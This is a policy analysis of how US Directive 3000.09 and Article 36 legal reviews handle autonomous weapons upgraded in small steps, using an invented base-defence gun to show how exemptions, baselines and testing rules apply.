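Both versions of the directive require three officials to approve certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. In the 2012 version, these were the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the under secretary for policy and the under secretary for acquisition. The 2023 version replaced the chairman with the vice chairman and split the acquisition official's role between the under secretary for research, who approves development, and the under secretary for acquisition, who approves fielding.

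Before development, the officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they verify that the finished weapon, with its actual screens, training and procedures, has been shown to allow that judgment. The 2023 text is stricter than the old one. It added the risks to non-targets, a limit on the area of an engagement as well as its duration, and a monitoring regime to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

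These checks apply to the whole weapon, including functions that engineers added years earlier. A senior review should therefore reveal the cumulative change, even if officials have only a flexible standard for judging it. Ensuring that a weapon receives a senior review is harder.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2012 text has no rule for deciding when a modified weapon needs a new review, but the 2023 text has two. First, an autonomous weapon that nobody has reviewed needs a senior review, even if it was made by modifying a non-autonomous one, unless its intended use is exempt. Second, a weapon that has passed a senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved, so that the approval no longer covers it.

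| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade that makes a weapon autonomous | No separate rule | Review, unless the use is exempt |
| Later changes to an approved weapon | No rule on a new review | New review if they differ substantially from what was approved |
| Supervised defence of staffed bases and crewed vehicles | Exempt, except for selecting people as targets | Exempt for materiel targets, and the weapon may be somewhere else |
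| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | Not exempt | Exempt for materiel targets |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | Exempt if designed not to pick new targets when the link fails | Exempt, with no separate condition about the link |
| Record of why a weapon is exempt | None required | Acquisition guidance must require one |
| Waiver for urgent need | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception |

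The definition of an autonomous weapon now refers to an "operator" instead of a "human operator". This change matters less than it might seem to, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

The missing condition about lost links matters more. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on a drone had to be designed not to choose a new target by itself if communications failed. A drone without this safeguard fell outside the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. The 2023 text has no such rule. If the developers intend the drone to choose targets after losing its link, it has an autonomous mode and the exemption does not cover it. But if they intend it only to continue towards the target its operator marked, and its software sometimes selects something else, the exemption seems to apply. The general duty to minimise failures still covers such a drone, so the safeguard is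 vaguer but has not disappeared. Jamming has made this kind of drone common in Ukraine.

Other changes tightened the rule. The 2023 text was the first to define a "specific target group", and the definition excludes whole classes of targets. Under the older text, a programme office could more easily have argued that an operator who chose "enemy quadcopters" had selected a group.

### The exemptions

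The 2023 directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a proposed weapon or modification needs a senior review. The chart has four questions, and if the answer to any of them is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process instead.

1. Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, or do its developers intend it only for semi-autonomous use?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel (equipment, not people) to defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks?
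3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against materiel?

Phalanx was built to defend against time-critical attacks, which leave very little time to respond, and saturation attacks, which have so many parts that they could overwhelm the defenders.

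In 2023, the directive widened the exemption for defending bases and ships, so a supervised weapon may now defend them over a network from another location. It also added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which has fewer conditions. This exemption is not limited to local defence or to time-critical or saturation attacks. A gun on a robotic vehicle could therefore be exempt when it fires at a single slow drone, while the same gun on a crewed vehicle might need a senior review to do so.

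The armed service that wants a weapon is the first to judge whether it is exempt from review. The directive requires the services to submit weapons that need approval, but the department's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group advises on whether a weapon needs approval only if a service asks. An upgrade can therefore avoid review because its sponsors interpret an exemption broadly.

The directive's main safeguard against missing a series of small changes is the duty to document. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that the department's guidance requires programmes to record the determination that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding, whichever acquisition route they use. If these records were kept together, they could show how a weapon had changed over several upgrades. But each record only has to establish that the intended use is exempt.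 The directive does not require it to describe what has changed, or require anyone outside the programme to read it.

In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Under the 2012 text, three officials could request a waiver, apparently together, and it could not cover the legal review. Since 2023, any one of four officials can request a waiver, and the text no longer makes an exception for the legal review. A waiver can now remove the senior officials' duty to confirm that the legal review is finished, but it does not affect a separate paragraph that requires the services to obtain a legal review of any acquisition or modification.

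### What commanders may change themselves

Commanders can change a weapon's role without an engineer altering it, as the Azov officer's account of Ukrainian drones suggests. The US directive addresses this directly by requiring combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or a field such as special operations, to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions unless they have specific senior approval. The 2012 text already included this clause.

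Commanders must also use each weapon in line with its design, testing, training and approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. So if the department fielded a gun as semi-autonomous but the gun has a dormant automatic mode, a commander should not simply switch that mode on, even to defend a base.

These clauses cover changes in practice as well as equipment, so they are broader than most rules about upgrades. They are weaker against changes of degree. If a commander gives an operator six guns instead of one, or expects a decision in five seconds instead of twenty, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous. The rule that use must match training and doctrine might prevent such changes, but only if the doctrine sets numerical limits.

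### A gun with six upgrades

An invented example shows how the clauses work together. An army puts a remotely fired machine gun on a mast at a base to shoot down drones. At first an operator finds each drone on a video screen, aims with a joystick and fires. The army then upgrades the gun six times over ten years.

| Upgrade | What the operator still does | Senior review, 2012 text | Senior review, 2023 text |
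|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tracking | Finds and chooses each drone, and fires | No | No |
| Target identification | Chooses among objects that software has labelled, and fires | No | No |
| Ranking and firing time | Chooses a drone from a ranked list | No | No |
| Automatic fire at incoming drones | Can stop the gun | No, exempt | No, exempt |
| Defence of a distant base | Can stop the gun | Unclear | No, exempt |
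| Automatic fire at people | Can stop the gun | Yes | Yes |

The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to track targets automatically, and to identify potential targets and point them out to the operator. In both cases, the answer to the flow chart's first question is yes, so the gun goes through ordinary acquisition.

The ranking upgrade is harder to classify. The list allows software to prioritise "selected targets" and to time the shot, provided the operator still selects the targets. Here the software ranks drones before the operator has selected any. That is probably acceptable, since the list is open-ended and a ranking could count as another way of pointing out potential targets. But the 2023 glossary defines target selection as the identification of a target "for engagement", while the 2012 glossary defined it as the determination that a target is to be engaged. If the operator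 almost always takes the drone at the top of the list, it is hard to say whether the operator or the software identified it for engagement. The classification depends on whether the developers intend the gun to engage only what the operator selects, not on how often the operator takes the top-ranked drone.

When the gun begins to fire at incoming drones by itself, it becomes an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A modification that makes an existing weapon autonomous would normally require a senior review. This gun is exempt because it is supervised, its targets are drones, and it defends a staffed base against sudden attack. But if the army sets it to shoot any drone that loiters nearby with a camera, that drone is hard to describe as part of a time-critical or saturation attack, and the army should ask for a review.

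Next, the army moves some of its guns 15 kilometres up the valley, where they use the base's radar to shoot at drones heading for the base. The 2012 exemption covered "local defense" of manned installations, and officials could have argued about whether a gun 15 kilometres away was local. The 2023 text keeps the word "local" but expressly includes networked defence by a weapon that is not at the installation. For people living in the valley, this may be the most important upgrade so far. The land around the base was empty desert, but the guns that moved fire over a village and a road, and the operator who can stop them is watching from 15 kilometres away.

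The army then wants the gun to fire automatically at people who approach the fence. Neither text exempts this, so the gun needs a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The three officials will examine the labels, the ranking and the remote supervision for the first time, ten years after the programme began. They can still refuse the new role, but they would find it much harder to remove the earlier functions, because crews have trained with the automatic mode for years and the base's defences depend on it.

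The directive requires senior review when software chooses the person to attack. An attack on people does not require it by itself. If an operator picks each person from a ranked list and the software does the aiming and timing, the gun is being used semi-autonomously and needs no senior review.

Trucks could also be a step between drones and people. A truck speeding toward the gate may carry a bomb, which would make it a time-critical attack. If a truck counts as materiel, supervised automatic fire at it would be exempt, even though the driver may only have misunderstood a signal to stop. The directive defines materiel by referring to the department's general dictionary of military terms, so lawyers could dispute whether a civilian truck qualifies. The 2012 wording, which excluded "selecting humans as targets", leaves much the same doubt.

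### The same gun with an approval behind it

Suppose the army had first used the automatic gun to protect an unstaffed radio relay station. The exemption for installations covers only staffed ones, so this version would have needed a senior review. The officials might have approved it for fixed-wing attack drones, in open desert, against the decoys the enemy was then using.

Later upgrades would then have a fixed baseline. If each of six software updates adds one type of target, comparing each version with the previous one shows only one new type. The directive requires a comparison with what the officials approved, and by the sixth update the gun attacks seven types instead of one. At some point the target set differs substantially from the approved one, and the gun has to go back to the officials. Moving it above a village would also count as a substantial difference, because the directive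 requires comparing the operating environment too.

The gun at the staffed base could go through all the same changes without a review. Nobody ever approved a particular set of targets or surroundings for it, so there is no baseline to compare the new version with. The flow chart is applied to the gun's current intended use, so the result is the same however much the gun has changed. There is a rationale for treating the two guns differently, since people may die if a base's defences arrive late, while a delay at a relay station endangers only equipment. But the risk to the village is the same in both cases. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles also makes the distinction look somewhat arbitrary, because a robot truck is only equipment too.

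Each exemption has fixed limits. An exempt gun that is upgraded in small steps until it can attack people automatically will cross those limits and need senior review. Small changes escape that review only if the weapon stays within an exempt category, but the categories are broad enough to allow a great deal of change.

The protection for approved weapons has weaknesses of its own. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially", and the service that wants the change decides whether to submit it. The protection also applies only to changes that take the weapon outside the scope of its approval, which gives programmes a reason to ask for broad approvals at the start. If the officials had approved the relay station's gun for "small drones in any terrain", the six added target types and the village might all fall within that scope. This problem is especially awkward for spiral development,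 because nobody knows at the first approval what later versions will do.

The list of things to compare also leaves out some of what determines human control. It covers what the weapon attacks, where, and with what software, but not how many weapons each operator controls, how long the operator has to decide, or what information the screen shows. An army could put one operator in charge of six approved guns and plausibly report that nothing on the list had changed.

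### How many weapons have had a senior review?

There is little public evidence on this. In 2019, seven years after the department issued the directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required a senior review under the policy. The outlet suggested that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or any that did had received a waiver.

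The gun's history suggests that the count could be zero even without waivers. The gun became autonomous over five upgrades without a review or a waiver. LRASM had a similar result in practice because the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. If programmes mostly built semi-autonomous and defensive weapons, the directive would lead to a count of roughly zero, so the count does not show that anyone broke the rules. But the directive's best protection against small steps is its fixed baseline, which would have had no approved weapon to apply to in those seven years.

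When the department reissued the directive in 2023, it was still unclear whether any weapon had gone through the process, and no official count has been published since. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons.

Congress has meanwhile given itself a better view, through three of its annual defence acts:

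- The act for 2024 requires the defense secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and to explain the reasons for it.
- The act for 2025 requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- The act for 2026 requires notice of any waiver under the directive. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, it also adds legal reviews to the yearly report.

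The waiver notice closes a gap, since outsiders could not tell an unreported waiver from an exemption. The notice won't cover the gun at the staffed base, which never needed a waiver. The yearly report might cover it, because "deployment" is broad enough to include supervised defensive weapons. That depends on how the department reads the law, and the reports go to committees, not to the public.

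### The case for the exemptions

The exemptions are deliberate, and the U.S. Department of War has defended them as part of a wider system. It says every weapon must undergo testing, reviews and management oversight, and describes the senior review as "something more" for autonomous weapons that are not exempt. On this view, an exempt weapon skips only an extra layer of review.

An exempt gun is still subject to substantial requirements. It must allow appropriate human judgment. Trained operators must be able to understand its screens, and the service must certify that its operators have been trained. The directive still limits the time and area of the gun's engagements. Testers must examine later changes, and lawyers must review modifications.

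There are good reasons for exempting defensive weapons in particular. Their crews often have only seconds to react, navies have used them since about 1980, and a drone or missile on its way to a base is usually easier to identify as hostile than a vehicle in a town. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would also find it hard to carefully examine every update to every air defence weapon.

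Some of the best-documented failures of human control involved this kind of weapon. A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode is supervised and fires at aircraft and missiles, so it fits the exemption if its task counts as local defence. "Materiel" describes the intended target, which may have people inside. Patriots doing this job in 2003 killed three friendly airmen.

A senior review might not have prevented the deaths, though, since tests had already revealed Patriot's classification errors and the Army had not fully corrected them. Requiring approval from three more officials would have helped only if they had been willing to delay a weapon that the Army badly wanted. The argument for reviewing such weapons is therefore weaker than the accidents alone suggest, but the accidents do show that calling a weapon "supervised" and "defensive" is not good evidence that the supervision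 works.

Officials also presented the 2023 text as keeping the essentials of the directive. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) describes the core as unchanged and attributes the update to changes in technology, the security environment and the department's structure. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that the update "doesn't change the approval requirements" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He added that senior reviewers still made the final decision and that the new working group would gather the information they needed.

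This is a fair description of the process, which still requires two approvals by three officials, but it understates the changes to which weapons need approval. The new text loosened the requirement by extending the exemptions to networked defence and uncrewed vehicles, and tightened it by adding a rule on modifications to approved weapons. A commentator quoted by Breaking Defense thought the text was meant to give commanders and project managers a "green light", because they could now see what criteria they had to satisfy. Clear criteria make a review easier to request, but they also make it easier to design an upgrade that stays just inside an exemption.

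How well the ordinary checks work depends partly on how much time officials have for them, and officials are under pressure to decide quickly on counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a memorandum of 5 November 2026 from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. It requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates such defences. The requirement is understandable given the number of unauthorised drones over American bases, but Vincent mentions no similar duty to record the risks of an approval.

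The corrected copy also omitted the September version's sentence about a "fielding review" that a particular Pentagon lawyer would help coordinate. The Pentagon did not immediately explain why, and it is unclear whether the sentence referred to the directive's senior review. Nothing in the account suggests that the memorandum changes the directive.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

President Trump's memorandum on artificial intelligence in national security, NSPM-11, is dated 5 June 2026, according to CSIS. Its 90-day deadline for an updated directive therefore fell on 3 September, with annual reviews to follow.

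The order gives little detail about what the update should change. The White House wanted the update to account for the rapid development of AI, to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and to match the memorandum's general policy. That policy calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could mean wider exemptions or a higher threshold for a substantial difference. But it also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that people can monitor and correct, which could mean narrower exemptions or a lower threshold.

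One clause of the policy requires the government to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from quietly changing the software that labels targets. But it would not require the official who approves the change to compare it with anything except the version in use.

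No updated directive had become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the text of 25 January 2023 on 13 August, but that was three weeks before the update was due. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a text without releasing it, although it cleared both earlier versions for public release. If it has issued one, the defence committees should have received notice within 30 days. Until a new text appears, the 2023 modification clauses are the latest available to the public.

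The annual review covers the directive, not individual weapons, so it will not by itself bring the gun at the staffed base to anyone's attention. It could help if the reviewers looked at how programmes had used the exemptions over the past year. But it also creates a way for the directive itself to loosen in small steps. Each year's revision might widen an exemption slightly, and the explanation to Congress would describe the change from the previous year's text.

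According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the 2023 review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer alter it by itself. The bill that the committee largely followed (U.S. Senate, 2026) has a review clause that also covers "supporting artificial intelligence capabilities", which might include targeting software that the directive leaves out. But the same clause provides for exemptions. If Congress copies the present exemptions into law, a later Pentagon would find it harder to widen or narrow them.

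## Do legal reviews reopen when a weapon is upgraded?

Legal reviews usually reopen when an upgrade changes what a weapon can do or how an armed force will use it. But states set different thresholds, and the lawyers often have no reason to ask what the operator still does. In the United States, modified weapons need a legal review even if the autonomy directive exempts them from senior review. Lawyers should therefore review the gun at the staffed base several times during its ten years of upgrades.

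### Why everything depends on the word "new"

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare. A means of warfare is, roughly, equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack without being a weapon itself, such as software that identifies targets. A method is a way of using weapons, such as bombing from high altitude. The state must determine, while studying, developing, acquiring or adopting any of these, whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The state cannot field a weapon whose use would always be unlawful, and must restrict one whose use would sometimes be unlawful.

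Article 36 binds the more than 170 states party to the protocol, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Israel are not parties but review their weapons anyway. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, which means many parties probably ignore the obligation. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), which takes its name from the rule, notes that no international body checks compliance and that states need not show their reviews to anyone.

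The treaty does not define "new". If a weapon with new software is legally still the same weapon, the state can keep relying on its approval of the first version.

*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), takes a broad view of which weapons need legal review. Under the guide, a weapon is new to a state that is acquiring it for the first time, even if other armies have had it for decades. States should also review an existing weapon "modified in a way that alters its function", and a weapon that has passed a review and is later modified. Because the rule for weapons that have passed a review does not require a change in function, read literally it calls for another review after any modification.

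The guide is not binding, and other writers set a higher threshold. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, reports general agreement that a modification should trigger a review if it might change the weapon's capability and effect. This also applies to weapons that a state acquired before it joined the protocol, which are otherwise exempt in theory, so an old gun may get its first legal review because of an upgrade.

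Buchan would require a new review only after a "material" change. Modifying software that defends a state's own computer networks so that it can pursue attackers into their networks would be material, but making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel would not. Most targeting upgrades fall between these examples, and Buchan would decide them case by case.

### Four national systems

| Country | Change that triggers a review | Who raises it and who reviews it | What the public can see |
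|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Any change in use or capability | Procurement teams supply the documents, and military lawyers in a separate centre review them | The procedure |
| United States | Any modification, under general policy, with a higher threshold in Army rules for weapons already in the field | The service acquiring or modifying the weapon, whose own lawyers review it | The rules, but not the classified reviews |
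| Sweden | A planned modification of any type of weapon | Government agencies must report projects to an independent delegation | Unclassified decisions, on request |
| Australia | For autonomous weapons, review continues while they are in service | The head of the defence force's legal services is responsible for reviews | The 2024 guide |

Britain reviews an unusually wide range of equipment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) lists target acquisition equipment, data links and software for processing target data. By that description, a lawyer in Britain would review an upgrade to something like the Maven Smart System, though practice may differ. The lawyers normally give advice when the ministry commits money to developing equipment, when it commits to buying it, and when the equipment enters service.

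They also record decisions not to review something, such as a new radio. Even then, they consider whether it changes the performance of a platform or related system enough to require a new review of that platform or system. This is a useful rule for upgrades, because a harmless component can change the weapon it is connected to. But *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the British trigger more narrowly, as covering weapons "modified for different use". Software that ranks the same targets faster might not meet that description.

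The United States has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol. Buchan notes that the US reviews cover weapons and weapon systems but not other means of warfare, which may leave out software like Maven.

The Army has a rule that works well for small upgrades. According to *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023), published by the Lieber Institute, a law centre at West Point, a legal review lapses if the fielded weapon is "no longer the same system or capability described in the legal review request". That description gives even the gun at the staffed base a fixed baseline, which the autonomy directive does not provide. How well the rule works depends on how specifically the request described the weapon. Adding automatic fire clearly ends the approval if the request described "a remotely operated gun whose operator selects each drone", but may not if it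 described "a gun for defending bases against drones".

Sweden's system is the most open of the four. Its agencies must report all weapon projects to a delegation that is independent of the government, and the public can request any record that is not classified. But the delegation's decisions are not binding, and in 2017 it was conducting only two or three reviews a year. A single drone with monthly software releases could need as many as 12.

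In 2024 Australia published a guide that extends the review of autonomous weapons from their inception into their time in service. Germany requires a review when a weapon is "significantly modified", and Switzerland requires one when a modification alters the weapon's performance or intended use. Dutch reviewers can make an approval conditional on another review after a set period. A lawyer would then review the cumulative change even if no single upgrade had been large enough to require it.

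Outsiders can rarely tell how strictly these states apply their thresholds. Buchan attributes scepticism about the rigour of reviews partly to their secrecy. The ICRC asks states to share their review procedures but not necessarily the results, and the procedures don't show how often lawyers decided an upgrade was too small to review.

### A lawful weapon can pass every time

Suppose lawyers do review the base's gun after each of its six upgrades. American reviewers ask whether a weapon would cause superfluous injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited class. The gun fires the same ordinary bullets after every upgrade, its users can aim it at a single drone, and no treaty bans it. It therefore passes after the upgrades for tracking, labelling and ranking, and when it starts to fire by itself. It might even pass when it starts to fire at people,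 if tests show that it can tell attackers from civilians in at least some surroundings.

The three questions would also not cover a steady fall in the time an operator has to decide, because no rule makes a weapon unlawful for leaving its operator little time.

Traditional legal reviews deliberately cover only whether a weapon can be used lawfully. They leave its actual use to commanders and operators, as Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). In the United States, lawyers always review specific operations at a second stage, in addition to reviewing new weapons, according to a government statement reproduced in *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare* by CCDCOE, a NATO-linked research centre in Estonia.

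The division of work makes sense for a rifle, because the lawfulness of a shot depends almost entirely on the person who takes it, but it makes less sense when an upgrade moves part of that person's decision into software. The lawyer who reviews a strike will see a plan and a list of targets. The plan would not show that software now checks each target in place of two analysts.

Reviewers can reduce this problem by attaching conditions to an approval. By 2017, the Dutch had approved very few weapons without conditions. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but badly otherwise. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that limits its use to the conditions in which it works well. A reviewer could also require that an operator have at least 30 seconds per target. An upgrade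 that cut the time to 25 seconds would then fall outside the approval. In the United States, however, the reviewing lawyer can generally only advise others to adopt conditions.

Reviewers must also decide what use to assume, because they have to consider a weapon's normal or expected use but not every possible misuse. If the manual says that an operator examines each target, a reviewer may take that as the expected use. But if trials show that crews approve nearly every recommendation within two seconds, that is how people will use the weapon, and calling it misuse would defeat the purpose of the review.

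### Is a loss of control already unlawful?

There is a serious argument that the law already protects human control. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction), not to attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and to take feasible steps to reduce that harm (precautions). According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, these obligations fall on states and individuals, not machines. If an upgrade leaves nobody able to make these judgments, the weapon's expected use would be unlawful in at least some circumstances, and a reviewer applying Article 36 would have to say so.

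In one of Buchan's examples, the lawfulness of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. A soldier who fires blindly into a wood after hearing a rustle has probably made an indiscriminate attack. The same shot from the same weapon would probably not be indiscriminate if the soldier had intelligence that the enemy was about to attack from the wood. An upgrade that changes what operators know about their targets could therefore change whether their attacks are lawful.

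Some reviewers are starting to apply these rules. Boulanin argues that reviews of autonomous weapons should check whether the system can comply with all three. Australia's guide adds what Copeland calls a "functional review", which examines software that performs targeting tasks and determines how much human control the weapon needs to be lawful. In March 2024 Australia planned to try this out over the next one to two years. Buchan thinks commanders must make most of these judgments on the battlefield, but that reviewers should check whether a weapon makes compliance harder. Buchan applies this to Where's Daddy?, Israeli software that tracks suspected militants to their homes, and thinks a review would have to require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each strike.

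This argument is right about extreme cases, but the rules are too flexible to prevent a gradual decline in human control. They require someone to judge an attack, but don't specify how close to the attack that judgment must come or how much the person must know. A ship's captain can plausibly judge an hour of automatic fire in advance if the sea is empty. An upgrade may also make attacks more accurate while giving the operator less to do, which makes it easier to comply with the law even as human control shrinks. An armed force may therefore be able to remove a great deal of control before it reaches the legal minimum.

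A more ambitious argument relies on the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and protects people under the "principles of humanity" in cases that treaties do not cover. Buchan writes that the clause would strongly constrain weapons that select human targets by themselves if it imposed a duty of its own. But Buchan does not think state practice supports this reading, and the American and British governments have both argued against it.

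Governments at the UN talks in Geneva have not agreed that human control is a legal standard in its own right. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises a November 2024 draft that would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons operating without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". In September 2026 the governments' experts adopted by consensus a report containing elements of a possible future agreement. According to a UN transcript, Turkey then said that the report's references to control and judgment create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control.

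According to Buchan and the ICRC's guide, a state should review its existing weapons again when it takes on new obligations that affect them, even if nobody has modified the weapons. If a binding treaty contained a rule on human control, lawyers would therefore have to check each affected weapon, with all its accumulated upgrades, against that rule.

### Tyres on tanks

In May 2025, lawyers and engineers at a West Point symposium discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that an autonomous weapon no longer recognises them. The weapon's users would need new software, perhaps within hours. Two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe the scenario in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* and argue that the single legal office that reviews modified weapons for the whole Army cannot keep pace with such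 changes. They suggest letting lawyers in the field make a first assessment, letting regional commands review changes to weapons that headquarters has already approved, or setting up a fast-track board.

W. Hays Parks, who reviewed the Army's weapons from 1979 to 2003, knew of no backlog or delay that the legal process had caused. But he mostly reviewed hardware, and new hardware takes time to arrive.

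McKee and Colclough leave open whether retraining the software on tanks with tyres makes the weapon new. The argument that it doesn't is that the weapon has the same purpose and has only regained an ability that the lawyers approved. However, retraining can also change which mistakes a model makes. Suppose that the original model recognises 90 tanks out of 100 and mistakes 1 farm tractor in 100 for a tank. When the tanks have tyres, it recognises only 40. The retrained model recognises 88, but it now treats tyres as a sign of a tank and mistakes 6 tractors in 100 for tanks. The retraining has repaired the weapon's ability to recognise tanks, but it has also put farmers in more danger by making the model six times as likely to mistake a tractor for a tank.

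Under Britain's rule, the need for a new review depends on whether "capability" includes errors. Under the US Army's, it depends on whether the original request stated an error rate or only said that the weapon recognises tanks. Buchan's test of material change probably requires a new review, since a sixfold increase in mistaken attacks would be hard to call immaterial. It would make sense to treat a retrained model as new if it would attack different objects from the approved version, or make wrong attacks noticeably more often. The purpose of the retraining doesn't reliably show whether either change has occurred. The new model would have to be tested on tractors before anyone could decide whether it needs a new review under such a rule.

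The same increase could come from ten updates of half a percentage point each, none of which looks material. Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, advises developers to keep logs that show a state exactly what changed between one release and the next. This advice is sensible and would make reviews quicker, but the developer would also need to keep the approved version and test each new release against it.

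Some systems may keep learning after they enter service, without anyone issuing an update. The ASPI Strategist's *Modernising defence must respect international humanitarian law*, from an Australian think tank, warns that this could make the earlier review redundant. Buchan shares the worry about unpredictable behaviour, and adds that without a technical explanation even good test results may be "more luck than judgement". Australia's guide supports continuous review of AI weapons, but Buchan rejects it, arguing that only a material change makes a weapon new. The disagreement may matter little in practice, because the only way to find out whether a weapon that keeps learning has changed materially is to keep monitoring it.

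### Old parts in new combinations

Some upgrades only connect existing systems. An army might link an approved drone to approved targeting software and to a radar that is not a weapon. A post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva warns that a state could avoid a review by claiming that no part of such a combination is new. The post adds that buying interchangeable parts faster would leave less time to discover how they interact.

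Most definitions allow lawyers to consider the combination. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. Equipment outside such a chain can still be a means of warfare. Buchan therefore thinks states should review Lavender and the Gospel, the Israeli targeting programs, even though people make the final decisions.

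The UN experts' report of September 2026 may widen the scope of legal review further. It describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this looser wording could bring networked sensors and software under Article 36 merely because they can contribute to an attack. The chair of the talks said the meaning had not changed. If Sari is right, lawyers could not review every combination of components in advance, because the sensor that finds the target and the program that confirms it may differ from one attack to the next.

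Soldiers also make their own combinations. Ukrainian units have fitted hand grenades with 3D-printed fins and dropped them from commercial drones. The Lieber Institute's article on field modifications separates three legal questions: whether the adapted drone has become a weapon system, whether the altered grenade is still the weapon that was reviewed, and whether dropping it from a drone is a new method of warfare. Article 36 requires Ukraine to address these questions, but its drone units reportedly shared new designs in chat groups and used them with little oversight.

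States normally review weapons at national level. The US forbids its troops to modify weapons without authorisation, while Britain allows lawyers to give urgent advice orally and follow it up in writing. The Lieber Institute article proposes that a legal adviser in the field first decide whether a national review is necessary. A review would be necessary if the change alters the weapon's mission or purpose, or significantly alters its performance. A modest increase in a howitzer's range would not require one, but changing its shells to scatter smaller bombs would. The Azov unit's extended-range drones would almost certainly need a new review under this test.

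The adviser is supposed to compare the weapon with the version that the state reviewed, which would reveal a series of modest increases. But reviews are often classified, and the adviser may never have seen the relevant one. Buchan cites experts at a 2023 meeting who said that users and their lawyers need to know the conditions under which reviewers approved an autonomous weapon, partly so that they can tell when it needs another review. An adviser without that information can only compare the weapon with the version the unit used before.

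## Does testing keep up with continuous software updates?

Automated tests can keep up with frequent software updates, but there is little evidence that tests with crews do. Lawyers and senior officials depend on testers because only a test can establish whether a retrained model mistakes tractors for tanks more often than before, or whether operators notice the mistakes. The Pentagon now wants faster software updates, and in 2025 it cut most of the staff of the office that oversees operational testing.

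### How the United States tests a weapon

A new American weapon goes through two main rounds of tests. In developmental tests, contractor and government engineers use instruments and controlled conditions to find out whether the weapon meets its technical requirements and why parts of it fail. In the initial operational test, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. A weapon can do well in the first round and badly in the second, for example if its radar tracks every target but its display confuses a tired crew. When engineers change the weapon later, testers may run follow-on tests on the new version.

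The armed services run their own operational tests. For programmes on its oversight list, DOT&E approves the test plans and reports independently to the defense secretary and Congress. According to a letter from lawmakers released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Congress created the office in 1983 after several scandals, including the failure of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in its tests.

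The Department of Defense's 2023 directive added testing rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The rules apply regardless of a programme's acquisition route or whether DOT&E oversees it, so they cover even the gun at the staffed base, which is exempt from senior review. After the initial operational test, testers must check that further changes have not degraded "critical safety features", using simulation and other automated tools where feasible. They must also identify any new operating states. DOT&E can order tests of each new or revised state. If the possible transitions between states have changed, the whole weapon may need another operational test.

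### Operating states and the paths between them

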